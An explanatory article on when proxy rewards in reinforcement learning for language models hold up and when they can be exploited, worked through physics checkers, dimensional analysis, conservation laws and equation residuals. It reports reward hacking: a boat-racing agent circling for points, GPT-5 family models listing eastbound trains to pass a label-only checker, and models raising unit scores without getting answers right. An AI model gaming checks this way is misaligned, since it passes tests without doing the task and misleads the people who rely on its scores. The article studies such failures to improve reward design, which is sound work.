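# When proxy rewards in reinforcement learning are robust and when they can be exploited

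## Rewards, proxies and automatic checks

Reinforcement learning is a machine learning method in which a system acts and receives a score, and an algorithm then adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Designers often can't compute a score for what they want during training, because doing so would take an expert's time or an expensive experiment. They then train on something easier to compute, commonly an automatic test. Better results on the test often mean better results overall, as the designers hope.

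A program can score a language model's answers to physics problems. In one problem, a block starts from rest and slides down a frictionless slope from a height of 5 metres, and the model has to find its speed at the bottom. Conservation of energy gives v = √(2gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²) and h is the height, so the speed is 9.9 m/s. The program stores this value, extracts the final number from the model's answer, and returns 1 if that number is within 5 per cent of the stored value and 0 otherwise. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues, 2026) used the same tolerance to train language models on mechanics questions whose answers came from a simulator.

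### Policy, reward and return

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, or state. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the state for a language model as the problem plus the text the model has written so far, and the action as the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. A reward is a number that follows an action, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the whole answer. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over problems and the answers the policy might write.

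The physics program scores only finished answers, so every token before the last gets zero reward. The expected return is then J = E[r(x, y)], the average score r of a complete answer y to a problem x. If scores are 0 or 1, J is the pass rate. However, a single score at the end of a long derivation gives no information about which line was responsible for it.

### True reward, proxy reward and reward hacking

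The designer of the physics model presumably wants answers that use the right principle, a valid derivation and a correct result. The true reward scores answers on these criteria, and here a physicist would have to assign it. Training instead optimises a proxy reward, the program's 0 or 1. The two rewards agree on many answers, but they differ when the model doubles the height and writes 2 × 5 = 10 m/s. The derivation is invalid, since twice a height is a length and not a speed, but the program returns 1 because 10 is within about 1 per cent of 9.9.

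Prabhudesai and colleagues encountered a less contrived version of this problem. In one of their scenes, a block sits on a wedge that can itself move, and a model could treat the two as a single object and still match the simulator's answer. To find such questions, they removed parts of each scene or made joints rigid, then ran the simulation again. If the answer stayed the same, they discarded the question, which removed about 15 per cent of the data. Even with this crude proxy as the reward, training on the remaining questions raised accuracy on mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad by roughly 4 to 7 percentage points across models from 3 to 32 billion parameters. The test set has only 77 problems, so each gain amounts to only a few more correct answers, but it appeared at every model size.

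A proxy can be useful without equaling the true reward. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call a reward misspecified when it does not rank outputs in the same order as the true reward. The numerical check is misspecified by this definition because it gives the same score to the energy argument and the doubled height. Whether this matters depends on how often the model produces the second kind of answer and how training changes that frequency.

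Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in a way that does not serve, or harms, the true objective. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known early example. The researchers trained an agent on a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets, assuming that points would track progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and rammed other boats, but scored on average 20 per cent more than human players without needing to finish the race. Goodhart's law, which originated in economics, states the general problem: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

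Papers define reward hacking differently. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) applies the term whenever optimising a proxy leads to behaviour that diverges from the intended objective. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, use a stricter criterion, that average reward rises while performance on the intended task falls. They also borrow a formal notion of "hackability", which depends on whether any pair of policies shows such a reversal. Neither definition requires intent. A model that doubles heights because it is bad at physics gets the same reward as one that has learned to exploit the tolerance.

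### Verifiable rewards

For several years, developers usually trained language models with rewards from a reward model, another neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly released family of language models, named an alternative called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR keeps the training objective but replaces the reward model with a function that tests the answer. The Tülu team assembled about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with known answers and half instructions with constraints that a program can test. An answer that passed received 10 points, and any other answer received 0.

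Automatic checks were attractive partly because they resist hacking. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that scores final answers by rule because reward models tend to be hacked. A fixed rule has no learned preference for length or a confident tone that a model could exploit. But as Wang and colleagues point out, a checker that looks at final answers ignores the steps that led to them, so a guess can earn the same score as a derivation. "Verifiable" describes the property that the program tests, which may be narrower than what the designer wants.

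Rewards for physics problems differ in how much of an answer they check. *P1-VL* (2026), a model for olympiad problems with diagrams, scores each required sub-answer 0 or 1 and averages the scores. *Physics-R1* (2026) adds partial credit for things like units that a program can parse.

### One step of training

Most training runs in this field use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a form of an older algorithm, PPO, that needs fewer computing resources. PPO trains a second large network to estimate the policy's expected reward, which serves as a baseline. GRPO estimates the baseline from the policy's own samples instead.

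A step begins with one problem and a group of sampled answers. DeepSeekMath used 64 per question; four are enough to show the arithmetic. The checker scores each answer, and the algorithm converts each reward r into a group-normalised advantage,

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Suppose the four answers to the block problem are these:

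| Answer | Reward r | r − mean | Advantage A |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = √(2gh) = 9.9 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| v = 2h = 10 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| v = √(gh) = 7.0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| v = gh = 49 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make answers with positive A more probable and answers with negative A less probable, in proportion to the size of A. When only the finished answer earns a score, every token in it receives the same advantage, so the algorithm reinforces the nonsensical step "v = 2h" as strongly as the correct use of energy conservation.

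The formula only compares rewards within the group, so giving 10 points for a pass instead of 1 doesn't change the advantages. A rare pass gets a larger advantage than a common one. If only the first answer had passed, its advantage would have been +1.73 and that of each other answer −0.58.

If all four answers pass, the mean is 1, every difference from it is 0, and every advantage is 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The advantages are also 0 if all four answers fail. A group with equal rewards therefore provides no training signal on that problem, so *DAPO* discards such groups and samples new problems until the batch is full. If the check is flawed and all four answers double the height, training neither strengthens nor weakens that habit on this problem.

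GRPO compares each token's probability under the new parameters with its probability under the policy that generated the samples. Once the ratio leaves a narrow range, typically 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further in the favoured direction no longer improves the objective. For example, raising a token's probability from 0.01 improves the objective only up to 0.012 in one round. This slows change but doesn't limit the total over many rounds, because each round starts from where the last one ended.

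### The penalty for leaving the base policy

The usual restraint on the total is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Write π for the current policy and π₀ for the base policy, the model before reinforcement learning. The divergence is the average, over answers y that π writes to a problem x, of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours answers that π₀ would seldom give. Training then maximises

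E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β sets the price of departure.

This objective has an exact solution, which multiplies the base probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the base model solves the block problem properly 30 per cent of the time, doubles the height 10 per cent of the time and fails the check otherwise. With β = 1, the optimum has 48 per cent sound answers, 16 per cent doubled heights and 36 per cent failures. Both kinds of passing answer have grown by the same factor, so their ratio is still three to one. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, describe training at this optimum as a filter that shifts probability towards answers that pass without changing their relative odds, whatever the value of β. In this idealised case, more proxy reward does mean more correct answers, but it also means more wrong answers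 that pass.

In practice, training differs from the ideal. *DeepSeekMath* set the penalty weight β to 0.04. *Tulu 3* tried a range of values and found that models that drifted further from their starting point typically had lower average scores across all the evaluations. DAPO drops the penalty, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it began, and according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), many implementations also drop it. The filter result describes an optimum that training without the penalty is not designed to reach.

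### What a check lets through

A check is an automatic test of an output, and the program that runs it is the checker. The outputs that pass form the check's accept set. Comparing the accept set with the set of correct outputs gives four cases, here with the physics program's 5 per cent rule as the check:

| | Correct output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the check** | Correct accept: 9.9 m/s, from energy conservation | False accept: 10 m/s, from doubling the height |
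| **Fails the check** | False reject: 35.6 km/h, the same speed in other units | Correct reject: 49 m/s |

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use the statistical terms false positives and false negatives for the two kinds of error. Accepting a wrong answer (a false positive) tends to make the model more likely to produce it, while rejecting a correct answer (a false negative) tends to make the model less likely to produce it. Developers have worked on both. *P1-VL*, for instance, instructs the model to leave the unit out of its final answer, and supplements its symbolic-algebra checker with a model-based one to catch correct expressions that strict matching misses.

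A check is necessary for correctness if every correct output passes it, which means it has no false rejects. It is sufficient if every output that passes is correct, which means it has no false accepts. Only a check with both properties accepts exactly the correct outputs. In the block problem, checking that the answer has units of speed is necessary but not sufficient, because √(gh) = 7.0 m/s passes and is wrong by a factor of √2. Requiring a word-for-word match with a textbook solution would be sufficient, but it would reject nearly every correct answer a model might write. The 5 per cent rule, taken literally, is neither necessary nor sufficient.

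Checks that are necessary but not sufficient are common, because a property that all correct answers share is usually easier to test than correctness. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied one such check for logic puzzles in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. The model receives descriptions of toy trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and has to find the rule that determines their direction, such as "a train runs east if it carries a red car". The checker tests only whether the proposed rule gives the right direction for each listed train. Every correct rule passes, but so does a list of the eastbound trains by name, which models from the GPT-5 family sometimes submitted.

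False accepts of this kind are also repeatable. Zhang (2026) points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that if the test suite for a programming task misses a bug, it misses it every time, so the same wrong program always gets the reward.

### When more proxy reward means better outputs

If a check never rejects a correct output, its pass rate is the probability of a correct output plus the probability of a false accept. Training raises this sum regardless of which part increases. Suppose a model starts with 30 per cent correct outputs and 10 per cent false accepts, for a pass rate of 40 per cent. If training moves these to 50 and 15 per cent, the model has improved and its pass rate is 65 per cent. If training instead moves them to 25 and 50 per cent, the pass rate is higher still, at 75 per cent, although the model has got worse.

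Experiments differ on whether training against a flawed check increases exploitation of it. Zhang trained small models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, against a test suite with known gaps. The share of false accepts was at its long-run level from the first steps and did not grow over 400 steps, and the untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. Helff and colleagues trained a model against their label-only checker. Midway through training, a gap opened between the model's reward and its score on a stricter test, and the gap kept widening. Li and colleagues describe the wider literature as similarly split between studies in which a model inherits its hacks from the base policy and studies in which reinforcement learning amplifies them. The setups differ in nearly every respect, so the disagreement could come from the check and the set of outputs it accepts, the learner and the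 errors it already tends to make, or the training process and how strongly it optimizes the reward. The question is which properties of each determine whether more proxy reward means better outputs.

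## What a check of units and dimensions lets through

Physics students learn to check that the units on both sides of an equation agree, and some reward designers have automated this check. It is easy to run because the program doesn't need the correct answer. It also accepts a great many wrong formulas, and a theorem Edgar Buckingham published in 1914 describes which ones.

### Units, dimensions and homogeneity

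A dimension is a kind of quantity, such as length, mass or time. A unit is an agreed amount of it, such as the metre or the foot. In *Using math in physics*, Redish (2020) explains the difference with two equations. "1 inch = 2.54 cm" is valid because both sides are the same length, even though the numbers differ. If x = 3 cm and t = 3 s, the equation "x = t" is invalid because the numbers match only in those units. In inches and minutes they become 1.18 and 0.05. People can equate or add two quantities only if the numbers change in the same way whenever the units change. An equation that meets this condition in every term is dimensionally homogeneous.

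Two quantities can share a dimension and still differ in units. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, a $125 million spacecraft, because ground software reported impulse in pound-force-seconds and the navigation system expected newton-seconds. A check of dimensions alone would have passed the faulty number, since both units measure impulse, so the program also has to track units and convert between them. *Automated Dimensional Analysis for PDEs* (Habera and Zilian, 2026) cites the loss as a reason to build unit tracking into engineering software.

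To test homogeneity, a program writes each dimension as a list of exponents, called a dimension vector. The International System of Units has seven base dimensions, but most of mechanics needs only length, mass and time. With the exponents in that order, velocity is (1, 0, −1), acceleration is (1, 0, −2), force is (1, 1, −2) and energy is (2, 1, −2). Multiplying two quantities adds their vectors, dividing subtracts them, and raising a quantity to a power multiplies its vector by that power. A pure number has the vector (0, 0, 0). Addition, subtraction and equality require identical vectors, and the argument of a sine, logarithm or exponential has to be a pure number.

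The formula for the sliding block's speed, v = √(2gh), passes the check. The vectors of g and h add up to (2, 0, −2), and the square root halves this to (1, 0, −1), the vector of a velocity. The formula v = 2h fails because it gives (1, 0, 0), the vector of a length. The 2 adds only zeros in both formulas, so replacing it with any other number would not change either result.

Some correct formulas fail the check. Someone who substitutes the value of g early might write v = 4.43√h, which gives the right speed in metres per second when h is in metres. A checker that treats 4.43 as a pure number rejects the formula because the right side then has the dimension of the square root of a length, not of a speed. The expression log p₁ − log p₂ also breaks the rule about logarithms when p₁ and p₂ are pressures, although it equals log(p₁/p₂), whose argument is dimensionless. Passing the check is therefore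 necessary for correctness only if the output keeps its physical constants as symbols and is written in a form the checker can handle, and if the checker has the dimension of each constant.

### The Buckingham pi theorem

The dimension vectors of n physical quantities can be written as the columns of a matrix, whose rank k is the number of linearly independent columns. By the Buckingham pi theorem, any dimensionally homogeneous relation between the n quantities is equivalent to a relation between n − k dimensionless groups, which are products of powers of the quantities in which all the units cancel.

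Solving for the quantity that the problem asks about usually gives a formula of this shape:

answer = (a product of powers with the right dimension) × f(the remaining groups).

The homogeneity check constrains the product. It places no constraint on f, which can be any function at all.

Habera and Zilian illustrate the theorem with the drag force F on a sphere of diameter D moving at speed v through a fluid of density ρ and viscosity μ. There are five quantities and the rank is 3, which leaves two groups: F/(ρv²D²), the drag coefficient, and ρvD/μ, the Reynolds number. Every homogeneous formula for the drag is therefore ρv²D² times some function of the Reynolds number. Stokes's law for slow motion, F = 3πμDv, has this form, and so does a drag that grows with the square of the speed. Stokes's law therefore passes a check of dimensions even for a ball 1 cm across moving through air at 1 m/s,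 where it gives less than a tenth of the real drag.

In mechanics the rank can't exceed 3, because there are only three base dimensions. Once a problem has reached that rank, each further quantity adds another dimensionless group. A problem with ten quantities has at least seven groups, so f is a function of at least six variables. The check therefore gets weaker as problems involve more quantities, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to use it on problems too hard to grade in other ways.

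### A pendulum and a projectile

The period T of a pendulum might depend on its length L, the gravitational acceleration g and the mass of the bob. The dimensions of these four quantities have rank 3, so the quantities form only one independent dimensionless group, gT²/L. The bob's mass drops out because no other quantity has a dimension of mass to cancel it. With only one group, the group must be constant, so T = C√(L/g) for some constant C.

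For a pendulum with L = 1 m and g = 9.81 m/s², C√(L/g) gives periods of 0.319 s, 1.003 s and 2.006 s when C is 1, π and 2π. All three pass a check of units, but only 2.006 s is the period of a small swing. Hofmann, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Sensemaking of physics equations*, use the pendulum to show that a reader who also checks that the period grows with length and doesn't depend on mass still can't tell which value of C is right.

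Whether C is constant depends on which quantities are on the list. The angle of release is dimensionless, so including it adds a second dimensionless group, and C becomes a function of the angle. A 1-metre pendulum released from 90 degrees takes about 2.37 s to complete a swing. The textbook value of 2.006 s is 15 per cent too short, but it still passes the check of units and dimensions.

The projectile leaves more freedom from the start. A ball leaves level ground at speed v and angle θ, and the problem asks for its range R. The four quantities R, v, g and θ have rank 2, because none of them involves mass, so there are two groups: gR/v² and θ itself. Any formula R = (v²/g) f(θ) is homogeneous. For a launch at 20 m/s and 30 degrees, three candidates are:

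| Formula | Range | Verdict of the check |
|---|---|---|
| v² sin(2θ)/g | 35.3 m (correct) | Pass |
| v² sin(θ)/g | 20.4 m | Pass |
| v²/g | 40.8 m | Pass |

The formula with sin(θ) is physically wrong, since it predicts the longest range for a ball thrown straight up. The formula v²/g gives the correct range for a launch at 45 degrees, which is a different problem from the one posed.

The check also misses another mistake in the same problem. If a program evaluates sin(2θ) with θ = 30 in radians instead of degrees, the range comes out as −12.4 m. An angle in radians is a ratio of two lengths, so by convention angles have units but no dimension. Redish would prefer to give angles a dimension, because people choose a scale for measuring them just as they do for length, but concedes that few physicists do this.

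### Which errors escape and which do not

The errors that pass fall into five classes:

| Error | Correct formula | Wrong formula that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical factor | Light intensity at distance r from a source of power P: P/(4πr²) | P/r² |
| Sign | Acceleration down a rough slope: g(sin θ − μ cos θ) | g(sin θ + μ cos θ) |
| Function of a dimensionless group | Acceleration of two masses over a pulley: g(m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂) | g(m₁ + m₂)/(m₁ − m₂) |
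| Missing term | Speed of a block that starts at v₀: √(v₀² + 2gh) | √(2gh) |
| Confusion of quantities with the same dimension | Work done by a torque: torque × angle turned | Work = torque |

These errors can be large. Leaving out 4π makes the calculated light intensity nearly 13 times too high. On a 30-degree slope with a friction coefficient μ of 0.2, the wrong sign gives an acceleration of 6.6 m/s² instead of 3.2 m/s². With masses of 3 and 2 kg on the pulley, the inverted fraction gives 5g instead of g/5.

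Torque and energy are the standard example of the last class, since both have the vector (2, 1, −2). A torque of 10 newton-metres does about 63 joules of work in a full turn, but a checker that compares vectors would also accept 10 joules. The same checker would miss a solver using the wrong mass in a problem with two masses, or the radius of an orbit in place of the radius of a planet. Problems tend to contain several lengths or several masses, so solvers have many chances to make this mistake.

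Language models make such errors. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training example in which a model wrote the bandwidth of a resonant circuit as R/(2L) instead of R/L.

The check does catch errors that change an exponent, such as a forgotten square root, a product in place of a quotient, a missing factor that carries a dimension, or the sum of a speed and a length. Redish recommends the check to students because people sometimes blend two formulas when they recall them. For example, someone who mixes up 2πr and πr² for the area of a circle will notice that 2πr is a length. The check can't help when the two formulas have the same dimension.

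Dimensional analysis comes closest to determining a formula when the quantities form a single dimensionless group (n − k = 1), as with the simple pendulum. Only a constant is then missing, and one reliable measurement would supply it. With more groups, further assumptions are needed. Redish derives the height h to which a liquid climbs in a narrow tube from its surface tension γ, its density ρ, the tube's diameter d, and g. These five quantities have rank 3 and leave two groups, so dimensions alone don't determine the formula. Redish first argues from physical plausibility that it should look like h = γ/(ρgdᵖ), and dimensions then require p to be 1. The full law also contains a factor of 4 and the cosine of the angle at which the liquid meets the glass, neither of which affects the units.

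Problems with a dimensionless answer, such as the efficiency of an engine or the ratio of two masses, are at the opposite extreme, because any pure number has the right dimension.

### Three versions of the check

Designers can implement a "unit check" in at least three ways, and these differ a good deal in strength. The strongest version tests the homogeneity of every equation in the solution. A weaker one looks only at whether the final answer carries the right unit. The weakest tests whether the unit names in the text are ones that a program can parse. Applied to the four answers to the block problem, they give these results:

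| Answer | Every equation homogeneous | Right unit on the final answer | Unit names parse |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = √(2gh) = 9.9 m/s | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| v = √(gh) = 7.0 m/s | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| v = 2h = 10 m/s | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| v = gh = 49 m²/s² | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Only the full homogeneity version of the check rejects the doubled height, which the 5 per cent rule of the previous section accepts. The 5 per cent rule rejects √(gh). A program that required both checks would accept only the correct answer among these four, because each check rejects the wrong answers that the other accepts.

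The strong version, however, requires the checker to parse every equation and have a dimension for every symbol. This is feasible when the answer is a single formula in variables that the problem defines, but much harder when a model writes two pages of prose and introduces its own notation. That is presumably why rewards for free-form solutions tend to use the weaker versions.

In *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026) trained two models that read images and text, Molmo 2 and Gemma 4, on illustrated physics problems and rewarded them for giving the final answer in the right unit. A separate language model judged each answer on several criteria, including its unit and its correctness. Molmo 2's average unit score on answers in the required format rose from 0.70 to 0.86 over training, while its correctness score stayed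 near 0.06 out of 1. Gemma 4's unit score rose from 0.77 to 0.88, but its correctness score fell from 0.26 to 0.14.

Among answers to the same problem, the unit score correlated only weakly with correctness (0.24 for Molmo 2 and 0.35 for Gemma 4). Lilienthal and colleagues consider these figures upper bounds because the judge scored both criteria in a single call. The correlation is probably weak because the question often reveals the unit. A model that reads "find its speed" can write "m/s" without solving anything. The runs show that a model can get much better at units without getting better at physics, though they don't isolate the effect of the unit term, which was one of several in the reward.

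The parsing version requires even less. *Physics-R1*, for instance, adds 0.15 to the reward when every unit name its program finds is recognised by a symbolic-algebra library, so a speed given in kilograms would earn the bonus.

### Pruning a search for formulas

Dimensional checks have a longer record in symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a table of data. The search is difficult because there are so many candidate formulas. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the longest formula in a standard benchmark of 120 physics equations, which has 40 nodes when written as a tree of operations and variables. There are about 10³² ways to fill in that tree alone. Fitting a candidate's constants to the data takes far longer than comparing dimension vectors, so discarding dimensionally inconsistent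 candidates first saves time.

NestyNet-SR first applies the rules for vectors to each operation separately, which misses some dead ends. Suppose the target is an area, two of the inputs are lengths, and the rest are pure numbers. The program considers replacing the two lengths with their ratio, and the local check passes because the ratio is a legitimate quantity. But every input would then be dimensionless, and no formula built from dimensionless inputs can give an area.

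To find such cases, the program examines the whole tree at once and treats the dimensions of the unfinished parts as unknowns. Additions, functions such as sine, and the target each give linear equations in the exponents. If the equations have no solution, no completion of the tree can have consistent dimensions, and the program rejects it without fitting anything. Solving the system usually takes less than a millisecond.

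NestyNet-SR recovered all 120 equations exactly from noiseless data, taking a median of 6 minutes per equation on a single processor core. In addition to dimensional pruning, the program fits a neural network to the data and uses the network's derivatives to split each problem into smaller ones, so the result doesn't measure how much the pruning contributed.

False accepts do little harm in this setting. A candidate formula gets no reward for passing the check and must still go through the numerical fit, where one with sin(θ) in place of sin(2θ) will match the data poorly. A missing 2π matters even less, because the fit adjusts the constants anyway. A wrong formula with consistent units therefore mostly wastes computing time. False rejects are more serious, because the program never fits the formulas it discards.

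### SymbolicLM: dimensional consistency as a gate

Yao, Hua and colleagues (2026) brought this use of dimensions into reinforcement learning with *SymbolicLM*. They trained a language model to write the formula directly from a table of data points and the name and dimension of each variable.

The training formulas came from a custom dataset of about 160,000. A program generated random expressions, then assigned their variables physical quantities drawn at random from a dictionary of 127 until the dimensions were consistent. Every target formula therefore passes the dimensional check, but because the quantities were assigned at random, a typical one isn't a real law of physics.

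After supervised training on these examples, the model went through GRPO with groups of eight candidates. The reward was

R = R_parse · R_dim · (w₁R_sim + w₂R_equ + w₃R_num),

where the w's are weights. R_parse is 1 if a program can parse the formula and 0 otherwise. R_dim is 1 if the formula is homogeneous and has the target's dimension, and 0 otherwise. Both act as gates: a candidate that fails either gets a total reward of zero, and one that passes gains nothing from that alone.

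All the positive reward comes from the terms in brackets, which compare the candidate with the true formula. R_sim and R_equ compare the two formulas' skeletons, in which a placeholder replaces every numerical constant except exponents. R_sim gives partial credit for the operators, variables and other features the skeletons share, while R_equ is 1 only if they are identical. R_num measures the numerical fit by R², with negative values set to 0. The result is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average of the data.

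The formula π√(L/g) for the period of a pendulum passes both gates although it is wrong by a factor of 2. It has the same skeleton as the correct formula, 2π√(L/g), so R_sim and R_equ are both 1, and only the numerical term separates the two formulas. If g is fixed and the lengths in the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre, R² for the wrong formula is −1.25, and R_num is 0. The wrong formula still earns w₁ + w₂ because its skeleton matches, and the dimensional gate adds nothing to this credit.

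Yao and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of test problems on which the formula's worst relative error stayed within a set tolerance. The results on their own benchmark were:

| System | Accuracy | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, a general language model, without this training | 1.2% | 0.018 |
| SymbolicLM after supervised training | 43.8% | 0.758 |
| SymbolicLM after reinforcement learning | 46.5% | 0.763 |
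| The same, with repeated refinement of its formulas against the data | 55.1% | 0.906 |
| PySR, an established search program | 50.6% | 0.865 |

Reinforcement learning added under 3 percentage points, compared with more than 42 from supervised training. The fractions for SymbolicLM are consistent with a test set of 256 formulas, so the gain from reinforcement learning would be seven more correct formulas. The refinement step, which feeds the numerical error of earlier attempts back to the model, added about three times as much as reinforcement learning.

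None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the dimensional gate, because the reinforcement learning run introduced all five terms together and Yao and colleagues don't report a run without R_dim. Their closest ablation removed variable names and dimensions from the model's training data. Accuracy was 43.0 per cent without this information and 43.8 per cent with it, a difference of perhaps two formulas. R² was slightly better without it. The scores with the information match the supervised model's almost exactly, so the ablation probably tested supervised training rather than the reward.

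The gate may also have had little effect because, before reinforcement learning began, the model had trained on a large set of formulas that were all dimensionally consistent. If the model already seldom broke the rules, most groups of eight would have contained no violation, and the gate would have left their advantages unchanged.

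## What a check of conservation laws or equations lets through

Under a conservation law, a total such as momentum or energy is the same before and after an event. Like a check of dimensions, a program can test this without knowing the correct answer. Unlike a check of dimensions, this test compares numbers, so it can catch a missing factor of 2. But each law gives only one equation, or one per direction for momentum. Most problems have more unknowns than that, so many wrong answers satisfy every equation.

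### A collision in one dimension

A 2 kg body moving right at 3 m/s hits a 1 kg body at rest. The collision is elastic, meaning that the total kinetic energy is the same afterwards, and the problem asks for the final velocities v₁ and v₂. The momentum at the start is 2 × 3 = 6 kg m/s, so conservation of momentum requires

2v₁ + v₂ = 6.

Conservation of momentum gives one equation in two unknowns, the final velocities, so its solutions form a line. A checker that tests only momentum accepts any pair on that line, including (2, 2), in which the bodies move off together, and (0, 6), which would double the kinetic energy from 9 to 18 joules.

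Conservation of kinetic energy adds a second equation:

v₁² + ½v₂² = 9.

Substituting v₂ = 6 − 2v₁ gives v₁² − 4v₁ + 3 = 0, which has the roots 1 and 3. The first root gives (1, 4), the correct answer. The second gives (3, 0), the bodies' initial velocities. Unchanged velocities always satisfy both conservation laws, so the laws can't exclude this solution, even though it would require the heavier body to pass through the lighter one.

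To remove the wrong root, the checker needs the condition that bodies can't pass through each other. The body on the left must not end up faster than the body on the right, so v₁ ≤ v₂:

| Answer (v₁, v₂) | Momentum | Kinetic energy | v₁ ≤ v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| (3, 0) | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| (2, 2) | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| (0, 6) | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Textbooks often use the equation v₂ − v₁ = 3 instead, which means that the bodies separate as fast as they approached. It comes from dividing the energy equation by the momentum equation. The division is valid only if the velocities have changed, so it discards (3, 0).

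### Larger systems

For a collision between two bodies in one dimension, conservation of momentum and energy allows only two possible pairs of final velocities. Two discs colliding in a plane have four unknown velocity components, but the laws supply only three equations, so a continuous range of outcomes passes the check. The discs' final directions also depend on where they touch, which these equations don't include.

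The shortage of equations is far worse for a fluid. *Towards Reasoning for PDE Foundation Models*, a 2025 paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, studied a gas on a grid of 128 × 128 cells. (PDE stands for partial differential equation.) Each cell has a density, a pressure and two velocity components, which makes 65,536 numbers at every time step. Conservation of mass, energy and the two components of momentum gives four equations.

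*Towards Reasoning for PDE Foundation Models* used conservation of mass to choose between predictions. At each time step, a neural network predicted the next state of the gas 1,000 times with random variation, and a program kept the candidate whose total mass had changed least. Across six kinds of flow and three versions of the network, the true error rose in 8 of the 18 settings, and the changes ranged from a 17 per cent reduction to a 7 per cent increase. A scoring network trained to rank candidates by their true error did better in 17 of the 18.

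The paper attributes the poor results to training data that violates conservation of mass. The weakness of the check probably contributed too, because a candidate can have exactly the right total mass with the gas in the wrong places. The candidate with the best total among 1,000 may therefore not be the most accurate.

### Conservation laws applied where they do not hold

Suppose the two colliding bodies are lumps of clay that stick together. The correct answer is now (2, 2), and 3 of the 9 joules of kinetic energy become heat. A checker that still requires conservation of kinetic energy rejects this answer and accepts (1, 4). Passing the check is then neither necessary nor sufficient for being correct, and training against it teaches the model to treat a sticking collision as elastic.

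The error can be enormous when a problem has several stages. Suppose a 10-gram bullet travelling at 400 m/s lodges in a hanging block, and together they have a mass of 2 kg. Conservation of momentum during the impact gives them a speed of 2 m/s, and conservation of mechanical energy during the swing gives a rise of 20 cm. A solver who applies energy conservation to the whole process assumes that all 800 joules of the bullet's kinetic energy go into lifting the block and bullet, and gets 41 metres. A check that compares only the initial and final energy would reward this wrong answer.

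Any reward with a conservation penalty, such as the one in *Physics-R1*, therefore depends on correctly deciding which quantities stay constant and during which stage. This is often the hard part of the problem. *PhysElite* (2026) classified 100 wrong answers that Claude Opus 4.6 gave to olympiad problems and attributed 25 to misapplied physical laws of any kind, compared with 6 to numerical errors. In one case, the model treated "rope tension is zero" as meaning that the whole system was in free fall.

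A model can also state a law correctly but fail to apply it. *InPhyRe Discovers* (2025) showed models the first frame of a collision video and asked how an object's velocity would change. The models exceeded 80 per cent accuracy in only 6 of 39 tests, although their answers could correctly state that an elastic collision conserves kinetic energy. A checker that looked for a statement of the right law would have passed many of those answers.

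### The residual of a differential equation

A differential equation imposes a condition at every point in space and time, so it supplies far more equations than a few conserved totals. The heat equation, for example, describes the temperature u at position x and time t in a thin rod:

∂u/∂t = α ∂²u/∂x²,

where α measures how quickly heat spreads. Moving everything to one side gives the residual,

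R[u] = ∂u/∂t − α ∂²u/∂x².

An exact solution has a residual of zero everywhere. For any other candidate, a checker can calculate the residual at many points and average the squares.

A rod 1 metre long has both ends kept at 0 degrees and an initial temperature of sin(πx). The correct solution is exp(−απ²t) sin(πx), which decays towards zero over time. The function u = 0 is wrong, because it describes a rod that was at 0 degrees everywhere from the start. But all its derivatives are zero, so its residual in the heat equation is zero. It also has the right temperature at the ends, so only a check of the initial condition would reject it.

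If the check also omits the boundary data, it accepts any constant, any straight line a + bx, and less obvious functions such as x² + 2αt. The equation is linear, so the correct solution plus any of these also passes.

A grid of 100 positions and 100 times has 10,000 unknown temperatures. A standard numerical scheme gives one equation for each interior position at each time step, or 98 × 99 = 9,702 equations. This leaves 298 temperatures free, which are the initial temperatures and the later temperatures at the two ends. Every choice of them gives a different solution with zero residual on the grid.

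Numerical solutions usually have a small, nonzero residual when a checker approximates the derivatives differently from the solver. If u = 0 satisfies the equation exactly, a checker that ranks candidates by residual alone therefore ranks it above a good numerical solution.

### Trivial solutions in physics-informed neural networks

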